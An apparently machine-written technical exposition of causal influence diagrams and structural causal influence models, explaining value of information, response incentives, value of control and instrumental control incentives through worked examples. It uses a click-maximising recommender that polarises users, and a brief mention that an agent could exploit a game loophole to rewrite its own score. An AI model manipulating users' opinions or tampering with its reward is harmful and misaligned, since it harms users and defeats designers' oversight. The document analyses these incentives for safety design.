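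The bet is therefore a but-for cause of the win in one model and not in the other. Dawid (2024), in *What Is a Causal Graph?*, raises this problem for any attempt to say whether an observed event was responsible for an outcome. Probabilities alone cannot answer such a question, and different equations that fit the same observations can give different answers. The storyteller gives us the equations in stories like "Backup", but in real cases someone has to justify them.

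### CIDs and SCIMs

Decision analysts drew influence diagrams to help people make better decisions. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, instead use them to predict the behavior of machine learning systems that optimize an objective. Their definition of a *causal influence diagram* (CID) is stricter than Heckerman and Shachter's. A CID is an acyclic graph whose arrows represent the causal structure of the whole situation, with three kinds of nodes:

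- *Decision nodes* represent the agent's choices.
- *Utility nodes* represent what the agent tries to maximize. No arrows lead out of them.
- *Structure nodes* represent everything else.

The parents of a decision node are the agent's observations. If a variable has no arrow into the decision, the agent cannot see it when choosing.

A CID shows which variables directly affect which others, but not how. A *structural causal influence model* (SCIM, pronounced "skim") adds this information. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, introduced the name, and both papers credit Dawid's hybrid as a forerunner. A SCIM has four parts, ⟨G, E, F, P⟩:

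- G is a CID in which every variable has finitely many possible values, and the values of utility nodes are real numbers.
- E contains one background variable for each node.
- F contains a structural equation for every node except the decisions. Each equation determines the node's value from its parents and its own background variable.
- P is a probability distribution over the background variables that makes them independent of one another.

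Independence means that the diagram must include any common cause of two nodes. If a user's age affects both her opinions and her clicking habits, for example, the diagram needs a node for age.

Everitt and colleagues consider models with a single decision, D. A *policy*, π, is a function that determines D from the agent's observations and D's background variable, which the agent can use to randomize. The policy has the form of D's missing equation, so adding it to F gives every variable an equation and makes the SCIM an ordinary structural-equation model. A policy is *optimal* if no other policy gives a higher expected total utility.

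Leaving the decision's equation blank lets us combine one description of the environment with any policy. If we assume that the agent follows an optimal policy, we can then calculate what it will do instead of specifying it in advance.

### The content recommender

In one of Everitt and colleagues' examples, an algorithm chooses which posts to show a user, with the objective of getting clicks. The designers want it to adapt to the user's interests, but not to manipulate her opinions to get more clicks. In the simplest version, the algorithm chooses between political and apolitical posts. The posts (D) affect the user's opinion (O), and both affect her clicks (U), so the arrows are D → O, D → U and O → U.

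Some invented equations will show how the model works. Let D be 1 for political posts and 0 for apolitical ones, and let O be 1 if the user's opinions become polarized. Let Z, the background variable for O, be 1 if she is impressionable, which has probability 0.5. The other background variables play no role here. The SCIM is:

- D has no equation yet.
- O = D ∧ Z. Political posts polarize an impressionable user.
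- U = 2 − D + 3(D ∧ O). Apolitical posts get 2 clicks. Political posts get 1 click from a user who is not polarized and 4 from one who is.

We cannot solve these equations, even if we know Z, because nothing determines D. To get an ordinary model, we supply a policy:

1. Choose a policy, such as always showing political posts. The missing equation is then D = 1.
2. Solve the equations in each setting. If Z is 0, then O is 0 and U is 1. If Z is 1, then O is 1 and U is 4.
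3. Average over the settings. The expected number of clicks is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5.
4. Do the same for other policies. Always showing apolitical posts gets 2 clicks in both settings, and choosing at random gets something in between, so D = 1 is optimal.

Once the policy is in place, interventions work as they did in "Backup". If we replace the equation for O with O = 0 and keep the policy D = 1, the user sees political posts without becoming polarized.

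| Policy | Intervention | Clicks if Z = 0 | Clicks if Z = 1 | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D = 0 | none | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| D = 1 | none | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| D = 1 | O = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last row also gives a *nested counterfactual*, in which the value we give to O is itself the result of another hypothetical choice. With apolitical posts, O would have been 0 in both settings, so the row shows how many clicks political posts would get if the user had the opinions that apolitical posts would have produced. This isolates the effect of the posts on clicks *through* the user's opinion. Everitt and colleagues use equations because equations make such quantities well defined.

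A policy can also depend on what the agent observes. Let I be a new structure node that is 1 if the user is impressionable, so that O = D ∧ I, and add an arrow from I to D. The algorithm can now follow the policy D = I, which shows political posts only to impressionable users. It gets 4 clicks from impressionable users and 2 from the others, for an average of 3. If we then *intervene* to set D to 1, we erase the arrow from I to D, and the average falls back to 2.5.

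The SCIM thus takes its graph, equations and interventions from structural-equation models, but not a definition of actual causation. Everitt and colleagues use the definitions of a model and an intervention from chapter 7 of Pearl's *Causality*, but not his definition of an actual cause from chapter 10. After choosing a policy and a setting, one could run the active-route test on the recommender as on any other model. But an incentive depends on what an optimal agent stands to gain, which one can work out before the user has seen any posts.

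### Why every arrow has to be causal

Heckerman and Shachter's weaker condition is not enough for this purpose. Everitt and colleagues show in an appendix that two diagrams can meet it and give all the same probabilities under every policy, yet imply different incentives.

We can construct such a case from the recommender by supposing that every user is impressionable, so that O = D. Consider two possible equations for clicks:

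| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion | O = D | O = D |
| Clicks | U = 2 + 2O | U = 2 + 2D |
| Arrows | D → O → U | D → O and D → U |
| Clicks with political posts | 4 | 4 |
| Clicks with apolitical posts | 2 | 2 |
| Clicks with political posts if we set O = 0 | 2 | 4 |

In both models, political posts polarize the user and get 4 clicks. In Model 1 they get more clicks *because* they polarize her, so the algorithm has an incentive to influence her opinion. In Model 2 she clicks on political posts whatever her opinion, and the polarization is a side effect. The designers could try every policy and record every post, opinion and click without learning which model is correct. To find out, they would have to change the user's opinion separately from the posts, or know how opinions affect clicking.

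The direction of arrows between variables that the decision cannot affect also matters. Suppose half of users give each of two answers to a survey question, and the company copies each user's answer into the profile that the algorithm observes. The correct arrow runs from the answer to the profile. Reversing it would not change any probabilities, since the two always match. Heckerman and Shachter's condition also permits the reversal, because the algorithm's decision affects neither variable. But changing the answer in the model changes the profile, and so possibly which posts the algorithm chooses, only if the arrow runs in the correct direction.

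Dawid warns against reading causation into arrows that represent only probabilities. The graphs A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C all imply the same thing, that A and C are independent given B, so we cannot infer the arrows' directions from data that show this independence. For a CID, the directions have to come from another source, such as an experiment or knowledge of how the system works.

### Open trails and d-separation

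The arrows in a CID represent causes, but we can also use them to work out whether one variable can carry information about another. The standard method for this is *d-separation*. Such information matters for incentives because an agent may benefit from observing a variable that doesn't affect its utility but carries information about one that does.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) introduces causal graphs with an example from Pearl that also illustrates d-separation. A burglar or a small earthquake can set off an alarm, and the alarm can prompt a call from the security company. The arrows are Burglar → Alarm ← Earthquake and Alarm → Call.

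A *trail* is a chain of arrows that can point in any direction. Whether information can flow along it depends on which variables we observe. Every three neighboring nodes on a trail form one of these patterns:

- A *chain*, A → B → C, is open unless we observe B. The call is evidence of a burglar, but if we already know whether the alarm went off, the call tells us nothing more.
- A *fork*, A ← B → C, is also open unless we observe B. A barometer reading is evidence of a coming storm because air pressure affects both, but it adds nothing once we know the pressure.
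- A *collider*, A → B ← C, is closed unless we observe B or one of its descendants. A burglar tells us nothing about earthquakes until we learn that the alarm went off or that the company called.

A trail is *open* if all of its three-node segments are open and neither end is observed. The observed variables *d-separate* two others if no open trail connects them, and the two are then independent given the observations in every model with that graph. If an open trail does connect them, they are dependent given the observations in some such models, though not necessarily all.

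Colliders are the least intuitive pattern, so a calculation may help. Suppose a burglar and an earthquake each have probability 0.1, independently, and the alarm goes off if and only if at least one occurs. The probability of an alarm is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. If we hear the alarm, the probability of a burglar rises from 0.1 to 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53. If we then learn that there was an earthquake, it falls back to 0.1, because the earthquake accounts for the alarm. So once we have heard the alarm, the earthquake is evidence about the burglar, although neither affects the other.

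### Two meanings of "active path"

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues follow common usage and call an open trail an "active" path. Such a trail can run against the arrows, and whether it is open depends only on the graph and on which variables we observe. Hitchcock uses "active" differently. His routes have to follow the arrows, and whether a route is active depends on the equations and on what actually happened.

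A path can be active in either sense without being active in the other:

| Path | What we observe | Open trail? | Active route? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglar → Alarm ← Earthquake | the alarm | yes | no, since it is not a route |
| Boulder's fall → hiker's survival | nothing | yes | no |
| Trainee's shot → bullet → Victim's death | the bullet | no | yes |

In "Boulder", the direct arrow is an open trail because it has no middle node that could close it, but it is an inactive route because the hiker actually ducked. In "Backup", observing the bullet closes the trail, since Trainee's shot then gives no further information about the death along that path. The route is still active because observing the bullet does not change what killed Victim.

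The two notions are easy to confuse because both involve other variables whose values we know or hold fixed. In "Backup" without the bullet, S = ¬T, so if we *observe* that Supervisor did not shoot, we can infer that Trainee did. It then makes no sense to ask what else we would expect to observe if Trainee had not shot. In the active-route test, we *intervene* to keep Supervisor from shooting. We can infer nothing about Trainee from this, so we can still suppose that he did not shoot either.

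## Four incentive concepts and their graphical tests

Designers of an AI system often know which variables affect which others long before they know the equations. Everitt and colleagues therefore asked what one can conclude about an agent's incentives from the CID alone. They gave a graphical test for each of four incentive concepts that applies to diagrams with one decision. Designers can often use the tests for a system that acts many times by treating the choice of its whole policy as the one decision.

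| Concept | What it means for a variable X to have it | Graphical test |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Observing X would let the agent attain more utility | X is a requisite observation once we add an arrow from X to the decision |
| Response incentive | Under every optimal policy, changing X could change the decision | The minimal reduction has a route from X to the decision |
| Value of control | Choosing X's equation would let the agent attain more utility | The minimal reduction has a route from X to a utility node |
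| Instrumental control incentive (ICI) | An optimal agent's utility would change if X took the value that another decision would have given it | The graph has a route from the decision through X to a utility node |

### What it means for a graph to admit an incentive

A graph *admits* an incentive if at least one SCIM with that graph has it, even if others lack it. Suppose an agent observes X and then chooses D, and X and D both affect U. If U is 1 when D matches X and 0 otherwise, the agent needs to observe X to do well. But if U = X + D and D can be 0 or 1, then D = 1 is best whatever X is, so observing X doesn't help. The graph admits value of information for X, but only the first model has it.

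A graphical test is *sound* if, whenever it rules out an incentive for a graph, no model with that graph has the incentive. It is *complete* if, whenever it does not rule out an incentive, some model with that graph has it. No sound test based on the graph alone can rule out more incentives than a complete test does.

Everitt and colleagues proved that all four tests are sound and complete. If the diagram is correct, a negative result therefore rules out the incentive, but after a positive result we still need to look at the equations. Carey (2024) adds in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* that we don't yet know how often models have the incentives their graphs admit. The tests also don't measure how strong an incentive is.

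### Value of information

An observation is *material* if removing its arrow into the decision would lower the highest expected utility any policy can attain. A variable has *value of information* if it is material once we add an arrow from it to the decision. The definition leaves out variables downstream of the decision, because the added arrow would create a cycle. Ronald Howard introduced value of information in 1966 as the amount by which observing a variable raises the highest expected utility.

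The graphical test classifies an observation X as *nonrequisite* if the decision and the agent's other observations d-separate X from every utility node downstream of the decision, and as *requisite* otherwise. The test conditions on the decision because the agent compares its options one at a time, and X is useful only if it adds information about what each option would yield.

Everitt and colleagues apply this test to a university that uses an algorithm to predict applicants' grades. The algorithm observes each applicant's gender and high school, and its utility is the accuracy of its prediction. In this hypothetical population, race affects which high school a student attends, but gender affects neither schooling nor grades. The diagram has these arrows:

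- Race → High school → Education → Grade → Accuracy
- High school → Predicted grade
- Gender → Predicted grade
- Predicted grade → Accuracy

High school is requisite because the trail from it through education and the grade to accuracy is open. Gender is nonrequisite because every trail from it to accuracy is closed. Its only arrow leads to the predicted grade, which counts as known. A trail that continues directly to accuracy is a chain through the prediction, so it is closed there. A trail that goes back to high school is open at the prediction, which is a collider, but closed at high school, which the algorithm observes.

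We can invent some numbers to see the size of these effects. Half the applicants belong to racial group A and half to group B. A student attends a well-funded high school with probability 0.8 in group A and 0.2 in group B. A well-funded school provides a good education with probability 0.9, and any other school with probability 0.2. Students with a good education get high grades, and the rest get low grades. The algorithm predicts "high" or "low", and its utility is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 otherwise.

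| What the algorithm observes | Best rule | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | "High" for everyone | 0.55 |
| Gender and race | "High" for group A only | 0.71 |
| Gender and high school | "High" for well-funded schools only | 0.85 |
| Gender, high school and race | "High" for well-funded schools only | 0.85 |
| Gender, high school and education | "High" after a good education only | 1 |

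Race is worth 0.71 − 0.55 = 0.16 to an algorithm that does not observe the high school, and nothing to one that does.

Education also has value of information, although the algorithm cannot observe it. An agent may try to infer such a variable from what it can observe. In 2019, Everitt and colleagues gave the example of a system that recommends how many calories a user should eat to stay fit. The system would benefit from knowing how active she is, which it can partly infer from the step count on her fitness tracker. An estimate of her walking distance adds no information if the tracker computes it from the step count alone.

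The test is sound because, once an agent knows all its other observations, learning a nonrequisite one doesn't change the utility it expects from any option. The agent can even ignore all its nonrequisite observations at once. To construct an optimal policy that does so, we take any optimal policy, pick one possible combination of values for the nonrequisite observations, and have the agent always act as if it had seen that combination.

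### Proving completeness

To prove that the test is complete, we have to show that every graph where X is requisite has a model in which X is valuable. The open trail guarantees only that utility depends on X in some model, and X can still have no value there. In the model U = X + D, for example, utility depends on X, but X has no value because the best decision is the same whatever X is. Everitt and colleagues found this gap in a proof that Thomas Nielsen and Finn Jensen attempted in 1999.

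The correct proof builds a guessing game. Carey, Lee and Evans (2024), in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, outline it as follows:

1. Since X is requisite, the graph has a route from the decision to some utility node U, and a trail from X to U that is open given the decision and the other observations.
2. If the trail has no colliders, we place a fair coin on it and have the other variables copy the result, so that X shows how the coin landed. U is 1 if the decision matches the coin and 0 otherwise. By copying X, the agent gets 1. Without X, it can only guess and gets 0.5 on average.
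3. If the trail has colliders, we place a separate coin at X and at each fork, and let each collider record whether the coins on either side of it differ. U is 1 if the decision matches the last coin.

The simplest trail with a collider is X → W ← S → U. Here X and S are independent coin flips with values 0 or 1, and W is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The agent observes W and has to guess S. Neither W nor X alone carries any information about S, but together they determine it. If W is 1 and X is 0, for example, S must be 1. X is therefore worth 0.5, because observing it as well as W raises the agent's chance of guessing correctly from 0.5 to 1.

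If the trail has more colliders, the agent starts from X and uses each collider's value to work out the next coin. The trail is open only if the agent observes each collider or one of its descendants. When the agent observes a descendant instead, we can have the variables on the path from the collider to that descendant copy the collider's value.

### Response incentives

An agent's decision can depend on variables the agent does not observe. The grade predictor does not observe race, but it does observe the high school, which race affects. A policy *responds* to X if, in at least one setting, an intervention on X would change the decision. X has a *response incentive* if every optimal policy responds to it.

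For the graphical test, we remove the arrow from each nonrequisite observation to the decision, which leaves the *minimal reduction* of the graph. The graph admits a response incentive on X exactly when the minimal reduction has a route from X to the decision. For the grade predictor, we remove the arrow from gender to the predicted grade. The route Race → High school → Predicted grade remains, so the graph admits a response incentive on race but not on gender.

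This test works because there is always an optimal policy that uses only requisite observations. If no path leads from X to the decision through such an observation, this policy does not respond to X, so there is no response incentive. The completeness proof extends the guessing game so that X normally lets the signal through to the agent. Setting X to 0 blocks the signal, and the agent can no longer always decide correctly.

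Matt Kusner and colleagues define a decision as *counterfactually unfair* if changing a person's race, gender or other sensitive attribute would have changed the decision. Everitt and colleagues proved that every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute if and only if the attribute has a response incentive.

Suppose that in the invented population, whatever their race, 20% of students would attend a well-funded high school and 20% would not. The other 60% would attend one only if they belonged to group A. These figures agree with the probabilities above. The best rule predicts "high" for students from well-funded schools, so changing a student's race would change the prediction for 60% of students.

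A predictor could also be unfair with respect to gender, since it observes gender, but this would not improve its accuracy. Being fair with respect to race, however, would reduce its accuracy. Everitt and colleagues suggest withholding the high school from the algorithm, which removes the response incentive on race. With the invented numbers, this lowers accuracy from 0.85 to 0.55.

Withholding the high school also changes the value of information for race:

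| | Response incentive on race? | Value of information for race? |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm observes the high school | yes | no |
| Algorithm does not observe it | no | yes |

The second row is a reason for caution. If the algorithm later gained access to something correlated with race, such as an address, it could use that information to become more accurate, and the unfairness might return.

Value of information can also help distinguish reasons for a decision. The 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues discusses admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower admission rate than men because they applied to more competitive departments. Two universities might both consider an applicant's choice of department, one to fill each department with the right number of students, and the other secretly as a proxy for gender, to admit fewer women. The path from gender through department to admission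 is the same in both cases, but once the department is known, only the second university would gain from knowing the applicant's gender.

Carey and colleagues suggested in 2020 that one could combine the tests and find an incentive for unfairness only where an attribute has both a response incentive and value of information. The combined test would find no such incentive in the grade predictor, whether or not it observes the high school. That seems right if high school is a legitimate basis for predicting grades, but it is harder to accept if the concern is that the algorithm carries existing inequality between schools into admissions.

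In other systems a response incentive is desirable. We want an AI system's decisions to respond to its shutdown button, for example.

### Value of control

A variable X has positive *value of control* if the agent could get more expected utility by choosing both its policy and a new equation for X than by choosing its policy alone. The new equation may use only X's existing parents and X's background variable. The graph admits positive value of control for X exactly when the minimal reduction has a directed path from X to a utility node.

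The route may pass through the decision, because controlling a variable can help an agent by giving it better information. In the calorie example, a fitness tracker update that made the step count more accurate would improve the recommendations. The minimal reduction leaves out routes through observations that an optimal agent can ignore, such as the estimate of walking distance.

In the full version of Everitt and colleagues' content recommender, the algorithm chooses posts using a model of the user's original opinions. The posts and her original opinions determine her influenced opinions, which together with the posts determine her clicks. Every variable other than the decision has a directed path to clicks, so the graph admits value of control for all of them, including her original opinions.

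The smaller recommender that observes whether a user is impressionable is an example of this. Its equations were O = D ∧ I and U = 2 − D + 3(D ∧ O). Its best policy is to show political posts only to impressionable users, which gets 3 clicks on average. If the algorithm could also make every user impressionable, it would get 4, so I has a value of control of 1, even though no choice of posts affects I.

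A variable often has both value of control and value of information, but Everitt and colleagues gave examples in 2019 of variables with only one. If the calorie system has complete information about how the tracker's firmware works, learning about the firmware's designer would not help it, but making her a better designer would. Observing dirty gym clothes would help the system because they are evidence that the user has exercised, but making them dirty in some other way would not make the user fitter.

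### Why the intervention incentive was replaced

In 2019, Everitt and colleagues called a positive value of control an *intervention incentive*. The next year, Carey and colleagues objected that the concept covers events the agent cannot bring about. A chess program would always have an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even if none of its moves could make the opponent resign. The concept of an *observation incentive*, the 2019 name for value of information, had a similar problem. A pilot would have an observation incentive for the plane's altitude even if the altitude sensors were broken beyond repair.

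The 2019 paper had already acknowledged that, if we take the model literally, an agent cannot influence a variable that is not downstream of its decisions. But it noted that models only approximate reality, and that an agent may find a form of influence that its designers overlooked. For example, a player can make *Super Mario* run arbitrary code by pressing the right sequence of buttons, so an agent could in principle rewrite its own score.

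Value of control is therefore still a useful measure of what an agent would gain if it found such a loophole, but it is a poor guide to what shapes the agent's behavior when the diagram is accurate. Carey and colleagues proposed a *control incentive* to identify what shapes that behavior, and Everitt and colleagues renamed it the *instrumental control incentive* in 2021.

### Instrumental control incentives

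The definition uses a nested counterfactual. Let X(d) be the value X would have if the decision were d. Let U(X(d)) be the total utility if we set X to that value but let the agent decide as its policy prescribes. There is an ICI on X, given observations o, if every optimal policy satisfies

E[U(X(d)) | o] ≠ E[U | o]

for an alternative decision d. Everitt and colleagues' formula does not specify which d, but Carey and colleagues' version of 2020 requires only that some d satisfies it. In the terminology of causal mediation, the difference between the two sides is a *natural indirect effect* of the decision on utility through X.

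In the recommender that observes whether a user is impressionable, the optimal decision for an impressionable user is to show political posts, which polarize her and get 4 clicks. Apolitical posts would not have polarized her, so O(0) = 0. If we set O to 0 but keep the political posts, she clicks only once. Since 1 differs from 4, the algorithm has an ICI on her opinion. The same calculation gives a different result for users who are not impressionable:

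| User | Optimal posts | Clicks | Alternative posts | Opinion under the alternative | Clicks with that opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impressionable | political | 4 | apolitical | not polarized | 1 |
| Not impressionable | apolitical | 2 | political | not polarized | 2 |

The algorithm has no ICI on the opinion of a user in the second row, because no posts would change that opinion. It also has no ICI on whether a user is impressionable (I). Posts do not affect I, so I(d) always equals I and the number of clicks stays the same.

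The graph admits an ICI on X exactly when it has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node. If no directed path leads from the decision to X, then X(d), the value X would take under decision d, equals X in every setting, so setting X to X(d) changes nothing. If no directed path leads from X to a utility node, changing X cannot change utility. To prove completeness, we take a path from the decision through X to a utility node, let each variable on it copy the one before, so that U = D, and set every other variable to 0. The optimal decision is then 1, giving utility 1. If X took the value it would have had under decision 0, utility would be 0.

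Unlike the test for value of control, this one does not need the minimal reduction. The reduction only removes arrows into the decision, and in an acyclic graph no directed path that starts at the decision contains such an arrow.

All four tests can be applied to the full content recommender:

| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | ICI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original opinions | yes | yes | yes | no |
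| Model of those opinions | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Influenced opinions | not defined | no | yes | yes |
| Clicks | not defined | no | yes | yes |

If a graph admits an ICI on a variable other than the decision, it also admits value of control on that variable, because the route from the decision to utility passes through it. But a particular model can have an ICI without positive value of control. Suppose every user is impressionable. The algorithm then shows everyone political posts, polarizes them all, and gets 4 clicks from each. This is the maximum, so direct control of their opinions would add nothing. There is still an ICI, because the algorithm would get only 1 click from each user if they were not polarized.

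A path through a variable does not guarantee an ICI on that variable either, even when each arrow on the path can make a difference. Suppose political posts always polarize the user, and she clicks if the posts are political *or* she is polarized, so O = D and U = D ∨ O. Showing political posts is optimal. If we gave her the opinion that apolitical posts would have produced, she would still click, because the posts are political. This model therefore has no ICI on her opinion, although its graph admits one.

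The definition ignores side effects that make no difference to utility, even if every optimal policy produces them. But it covers side effects that reduce the agent's utility, because it requires only that the two expected values differ. An ICI on a variable therefore does not imply that the agent benefits from its actual influence on that variable. Suppose political posts would get 5 clicks but tire the user and so get only 4, while apolitical posts get 2 and do not tire her. The algorithm then has an ICI on her tiredness, although it would get more clicks if she were not tired.

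Carey and colleagues also warn that the absence of an ICI on one variable means little if another variable is a proxy for it, because an incentive to control the proxy could lead an agent to make the same decisions as an incentive to control the original variable.

### Several decisions

When an agent makes several decisions, the usefulness of an observation at one decision can depend on what the agent does at another. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proves a complete test of whether an observation can be useful, for one large class of diagrams with several decisions. A diagram is *soluble* if we can order its decisions so that the agent can choose optimally at each one without knowing which rules it followed at the earlier ones. Every diagram in which the agent remembers all its past decisions and observations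 is soluble, and so are some in which it forgets things.

The test removes nonrequisite arrows one at a time, because removing one can make another nonrequisite. Imagine an AI system with two modules. The first reads a report and writes a memo. The second reads both the report and the memo and then acts, and the system's utility depends on this action and on the facts in the report. The test proceeds as follows:

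1. The memo is nonrequisite for the second module, which has already read the report. We remove its arrow.
2. The first module's decision now has no route to utility, so the report has become nonrequisite for the first module. We remove that arrow too.

The final graph does not depend on the order in which we remove the arrows. Dennis Nilsson and Steffen Lauritzen proved in 2000 that an observation has no value if the test removes its arrow. Van Merwijk and colleagues proved the converse, that any arrow left at the end has positive value in some model. This was harder to prove than in the single-decision case, because the trail that carries the information may run through other decisions. We can stipulate that an ordinary variable copies a coin flip, but the agent chooses its own policy at a decision node, so we have to build the model so that the agent benefits from passing the information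 on.

The result does not cover the value of remembering a past decision. Suppose an agent makes two decisions, observes the first when making the second, and gets a utility that depends on both. The first decision is requisite for the second, but observing it is useless, because the agent can settle both decisions in advance.

In diagrams that are not soluble, an agent can benefit from observing its own past decision. Carey and colleagues (2024) give an example in which the agent observes a fair coin when making its first decision, has forgotten the coin by the second, and gets 1 if its second decision matches the coin. If the agent can observe its first decision, it can always get 1 by copying the coin and then copying its first decision. If it can't, it gets 0.5 on average. The diagram is not soluble because the best rule for each decision depends on the rule for the other. For example,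 if the first decision reverses the coin, the second should reverse it back.

Sanghack Lee and Elias Bareinboim proposed a test in 2020 that also applies to diagrams of this kind. Carey and colleagues proved that one of its conditions is necessary, meaning that if a graph violates that condition, the observation is material in some model. They left open whether the other conditions are also necessary, and so whether the test is complete.

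The other concepts need new definitions when there are several decisions, as Carey's thesis shows with a combination lock. The code is 9-9, and the agent sets one digit with each decision. If it sets the first digit to 9, it has an ICI on the second digit. If it sets the first to 8, the lock stays shut whatever the agent does next, so there is no ICI. Carey therefore defines four versions of each incentive, depending on whether the incentive is present under all policies for the other decisions, all optimal policies, at least one optimal policy, or at least one policy.

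Each version implies the next, so we can rule out all four by ruling out the last. To test the last version of a response incentive or an ICI, we treat every decision except the one of interest as an ordinary variable and apply the single-decision test. The original tests therefore remain sound, but Carey does not show that they are complete for the three stronger versions.

### Several agents

The tests may fail in two ways when other agents are present. If we treat a rival as part of the environment, the tests allow for any behavior, including irrational behavior, so they may fail to rule out an incentive that would never arise against a rational rival. A rival who knows the agent's policy may also adapt to it. The policy then influences the rival in a way that no arrow in the diagram represents, and this could create incentives that the tests wrongly rule out. Lewis Hammond and colleagues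 extended causal influence diagrams to several agents in 2023, but Carey leaves a full analysis of incentives in such diagrams to future work.

Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, add two features to SCIMs so that they can model economies and computing systems. First, earlier variables can limit the agent's options, as when a consumer cannot spend more than she has. Second, a model can leave some of its inputs unspecified for another model to supply. This lets modelers split a long problem into stages and solve the last stage first. Benthall and Lujan cover only one agent but plan to extend the framework to several.

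## Where incentives and actual causes come apart

An agent has an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on a variable if its utility depends on what its decision does to that variable. The variables with ICIs can differ from those through which the decision causes the outcome the agent wants. To compare the two sets, we can turn stories about actual causation into decision problems by adding invented utilities, then apply Hitchcock's active-route test and Everitt and colleagues' definition of an ICI to the same equations. The results agree in some stories, but an ICI can exist without an active route, and vice versa.

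### "Backup" as a decision

Suppose Victim's death is worth 1 to Trainee, and he gets a bonus of 0.1 for firing himself:

- T has no equation yet.
- S = ¬T
- B = T
- V = B ∨ S
- U = V + 0.1T

If Trainee fires, his utility is 1.1. If he does not, Supervisor kills Victim and Trainee's utility is 1. Firing is therefore the only optimal policy, and it leads to T = 1, S = 0, B = 1 and V = 1.

For the active-route test, we set T to 0 and freeze the variable on the other route. For the ICI, we keep T at 1 and give one variable the value it would have had if T had been 0.

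| Variable | Active-route test | Active? | Utility if the variable had its value under T = 0 | ICI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullet (B) | S fixed at 0, so V falls to 0 | yes | 0.1 | yes |
| Supervisor's shot (S) | B fixed at 1, so V stays at 1 | no | 1.1 | no |

The results match. We could not have learned this from the graph alone, because it has a path from T to utility through each variable and so admits an ICI on both.

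However, Trainee has no ICI on the death itself. Victim would have died whatever Trainee did, so giving V the value it would have had under T = 0 changes nothing. Under the published definition, Trainee has an incentive to control the bullet but not the death it causes, even though he wants the death.

The table uses V as the outcome of the active-route test. If we used U, even the route through Supervisor would count as active, because setting T to 0 always loses the bonus. This is Hitchcock's loophole again, because no variable lies on the direct arrow from T to U. If we add a variable for the payment and freeze it at its actual value, the test gives the same results for U as for V.

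The example needs the bonus because an ICI requires a difference under *every* optimal policy. Without the bonus, firing and holding back would both be optimal. The bullet would make a difference only if Trainee fired, and Supervisor's shot only if he did not, so neither would have an ICI. If firing carried a penalty of 0.1 instead, holding back would be optimal and Supervisor's shot would have the ICI. Under the active-route test, the route through the bullet is active whenever Trainee fires, whatever the bonus or penalty.

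### "Boulder" as a decision

Now suppose an agent decides whether to release the boulder. The hiker's survival is worth 1 to the agent, and clearing the boulder away is worth 0.1. With S again standing for survival, the equations are:

- F has no equation yet.
- K = F
- S = ¬F ∨ K
- U = S + 0.1F

Releasing the boulder gives a utility of 1.1, because the hiker ducks, and leaving it in place gives 1, so the optimal decision is to release it. If the boulder fell but the hiker behaved as he would have without it, he would not duck, and utility would be 0.1. The agent therefore has an ICI on the ducking, but no route from F to S is active, just as in the original story.

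The equation for S has two inputs, the value of F that arrives along the direct arrow and the value of K. The two definitions examine different combinations:

| F on the direct arrow | K | S | Which calculation uses this combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | what actually happens |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | the test of the direct route |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | the test of the route through ducking |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | the ICI |

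The hiker dies only if the boulder falls and he does not duck. The active-route test never produces this combination, because it stops him from ducking by setting F to 0, which also removes the danger. The nested counterfactual in the ICI keeps F at 1 on the direct arrow and changes only the value of F that K receives.

The nested counterfactual separates the protection that the boulder's fall gave the hiker from the danger it put him in, which Hitchcock argued we cannot do. We only have to imagine that the boulder falls and the hiker carries on as if it had not, perhaps because he is looking the other way, rather than anything as bizarre as a boulder that appears in midair. This shows that the hiker's survival depends on his ducking once the boulder is falling, but it does not show that the fall saved him.

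If we remove Supervisor's variable from "Backup" by replacing S with ¬T, the equation for Victim's death becomes V = ¬T ∨ B. This is the equation for the hiker's survival in "Boulder", with the bullet in place of the ducking. The two ICI calculations are therefore identical, including the fall in utility from 1.1 to 0.1. But under the active-route test, there is an active route from Trainee's shot to the death only if the model includes Supervisor's variable.

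In "Boulder", adding M, the variable for the boulder's approach, makes the route through the ducking active, because we can then freeze M at 1. Adding M does not change the ICI. If we keep F at 1, which makes M 1, and set K to 0, utility is 0.1, as it was without M.

Adding the new variable here cannot change the instrumental control incentive (ICI) on K. The ICI depends only on how K responds to the decision and how utility responds when we set K. A new variable affects neither if the agent does not observe it and it leaves all the conditionals about the original variables unchanged.

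### ICIs and chains of dependence

Once we know the setting, an ICI on X requires that a different decision would have changed X and that this change in X would have changed utility. Lewis's chains of dependence have the same two steps, so both give the same result in "Boulder".

The ICI is stricter than a two-step chain, because the second step has to use the value of X that the first step produces. In "Dog Bite", suppose someone who wants the bomb to explode decides whether to set the dog on the terrorist, and gets a bonus of 0.1 for doing so. The second link in Lewis's chain is about what would happen if the terrorist did not press the button at all. But without the bite, he would have pressed it with his right hand. The bomb would still have exploded, so there is no ICI on the pressing.

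Like Lewis's chains, ICIs fail in late preemption. Suppose Billy throws and Suzy decides whether to throw. A shattered bottle is worth 1 to her, throwing is worth 0.1, and the other equations are the same as in the original story. Her optimal decision is to throw, which gives her a utility of 1.1. If her rock had missed, Billy's would have hit the bottle, and her utility would have been the same. She therefore has no ICI on her rock hitting the bottle, although the route through this hit is active and her throw broke the bottle.

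Between them, the four stories cover every combination:

| Decision and outcome | Active route? | ICI on the intermediate event? |
|---|---|---|
| Trainee's shot, death | yes | yes, on the bullet |
| Suzy's throw, shattering | yes | no, not on her hit |
| Boulder's release, survival | no | yes, on the ducking |
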